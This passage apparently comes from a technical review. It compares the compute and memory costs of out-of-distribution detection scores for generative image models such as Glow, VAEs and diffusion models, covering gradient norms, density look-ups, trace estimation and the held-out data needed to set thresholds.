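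EK-FAC needs still more preparation, with two passes through the training data instead of one. For the 512 × 512 layer, it stores about 786,000 numbers, three times the number of weights in the layer.

The layer-wise method stores far less data. The gradient norms of all 1,353 layers for 10,000 images fill about 54 MB. Dauncey and colleagues published these norms along with their code, so another researcher can try a different way of combining them without running Glow again.

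### Density look-ups

DoSE compares each new input with the stored training statistics. For Glow's three statistics and 50,000 training images, a direct computation evaluates 150,000 Gaussian kernels per input. This takes about 3 million arithmetic operations, at about 20 per kernel.

The network pass takes much more computation than the look-ups. In a three-scale Glow for 32 × 32 images, the smallest feature grid has 4 × 4 positions, so the network uses every convolutional weight at least 16 times. With 44 million parameters, one forward pass takes at least 700 million multiplications, and the look-ups add less than half a per cent. The proportion is smaller still for a VAE of the size Xiao and colleagues used, because 16 passes through its decoder take about 3.5 billion operations, while the look-ups for the five statistics Morningstar and colleagues use with their VAEs take about 5 million.

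Operation counts can be a poor guide to running time if the look-ups run on a CPU while the network runs on a GPU. A simple remedy is to precompute each one-dimensional density on a grid of, say, 1,000 points. Each look-up then interpolates between two neighbouring values, whatever the size of the training set.

Look-ups take a lot of computation and memory when there are many statistics. With a KDE for each of Glow's 1,353 layer norms, direct evaluation would take about 1.4 billion operations per input and the stored values would fill 271 MB. Dauncey and colleagues fit normal distributions instead, which take only a few thousand operations. DoSE's SVM version also takes more computation to set up, because its training compares pairs of training vectors, and 50,000 vectors form 1.25 billion pairs.

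### Diffusion models

Dauncey and colleagues report that computing the full likelihood bound of their diffusion model takes a minute per image. At that rate, scoring 10,000 images would take about a week. The bound has one term for each of 1,000 noise levels, so a single term takes about 60 milliseconds.

The term they use instead, for the lowest noise level, needs only one prediction. The network receives $x_1$, the clean image $x_0$ with slight noise $\varepsilon$ added, and predicts that noise. Apart from two constants $k$ and $c$, the term is the squared error of the prediction:

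$$-\log p_\theta(x_0|x_1) = k\,\|\varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(x_1, 1)\|^2 + c$$

One forward pass computes the value and one backward pass computes its gradient. At 60 milliseconds per image, 10,000 images would take about ten minutes.

The value depends on the random noise, so averaging over several draws could make it more reliable, but computation would grow in proportion to the number of draws. Dauncey and colleagues tried five draws, saw little or no improvement and kept one. On groups of five images, the layer-wise method's mean AUROC over the 20 dataset pairs was 0.879 with one draw and 0.899 with five. Individual pairs changed much more, from 0.420 to 0.695 on ImageNet32 against CelebA and from 0.972 to 0.822 on SVHN against GTSRB. With changes this large in both directions, it is hard to tell whether the extra passes are worthwhile.

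Novelty scores based on the input gradient don't need a separate backward pass for each image, because an image's pixels affect only its own term in the batch sum. The input-gradient norm that Wang and colleagues tested on an energy-based model takes one forward and one backward pass for a whole batch. Their third score, which moves the image through 30 small steps, takes 30 of each.

SCOPED, the diffusion score of Barkley and colleagues, also needs the trace of the log-density's second-derivative matrix. For a colour image with 3,072 dimensions, the exact trace would take one derivative computation per dimension, but a random estimate needs only one in total. If $J$ is the matrix and $v$ is a vector of random signs, the average of $v^T J v$ equals the trace, because the product of any two different entries of $v$ averages to zero. With one random vector at each of its two noise levels, SCOPED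 needs two forward passes and two derivative computations per image, compared with 1,000 forward passes for the full likelihood bound.

### Costs before the first input

Training usually takes more compute than any other part of the set-up, so a method that needs extra models requires a lot of it before scoring any input. WAIC with five copies of the 44-million-parameter Glow would take up 880 MB and need five forward passes per input. The PNG complexity adjustment takes the least compute of the older corrections because it needs no extra training.

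DoSE can also require another training run if the model has memorised its training images, unless someone fits the densities to held-out images instead.

Training can be shorter than usual for gradient norms. Stopping after 10 epochs instead of 250 worked for Montazeran and Köthe's Glow on SVHN and would cut training compute by a factor of 25, but this reduction is hard to plan for without a rule for choosing the checkpoint.

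Every score needs familiar images held out from training, at least to set the threshold. Bergamin and colleagues set aside 3,000 test images for most datasets and 6,032 for SVHN. The number needed depends mainly on the desired false-alarm rate. With 3,000 images, about 30 lie beyond a threshold set for 1% false alarms, so the true rate typically differs from 1% by about a fifth of that value. With 300 images, about three lie beyond it, and the typical error is more than half the intended rate. Raw likelihood also needs these images, so the requirement doesn't favour any of the scores.
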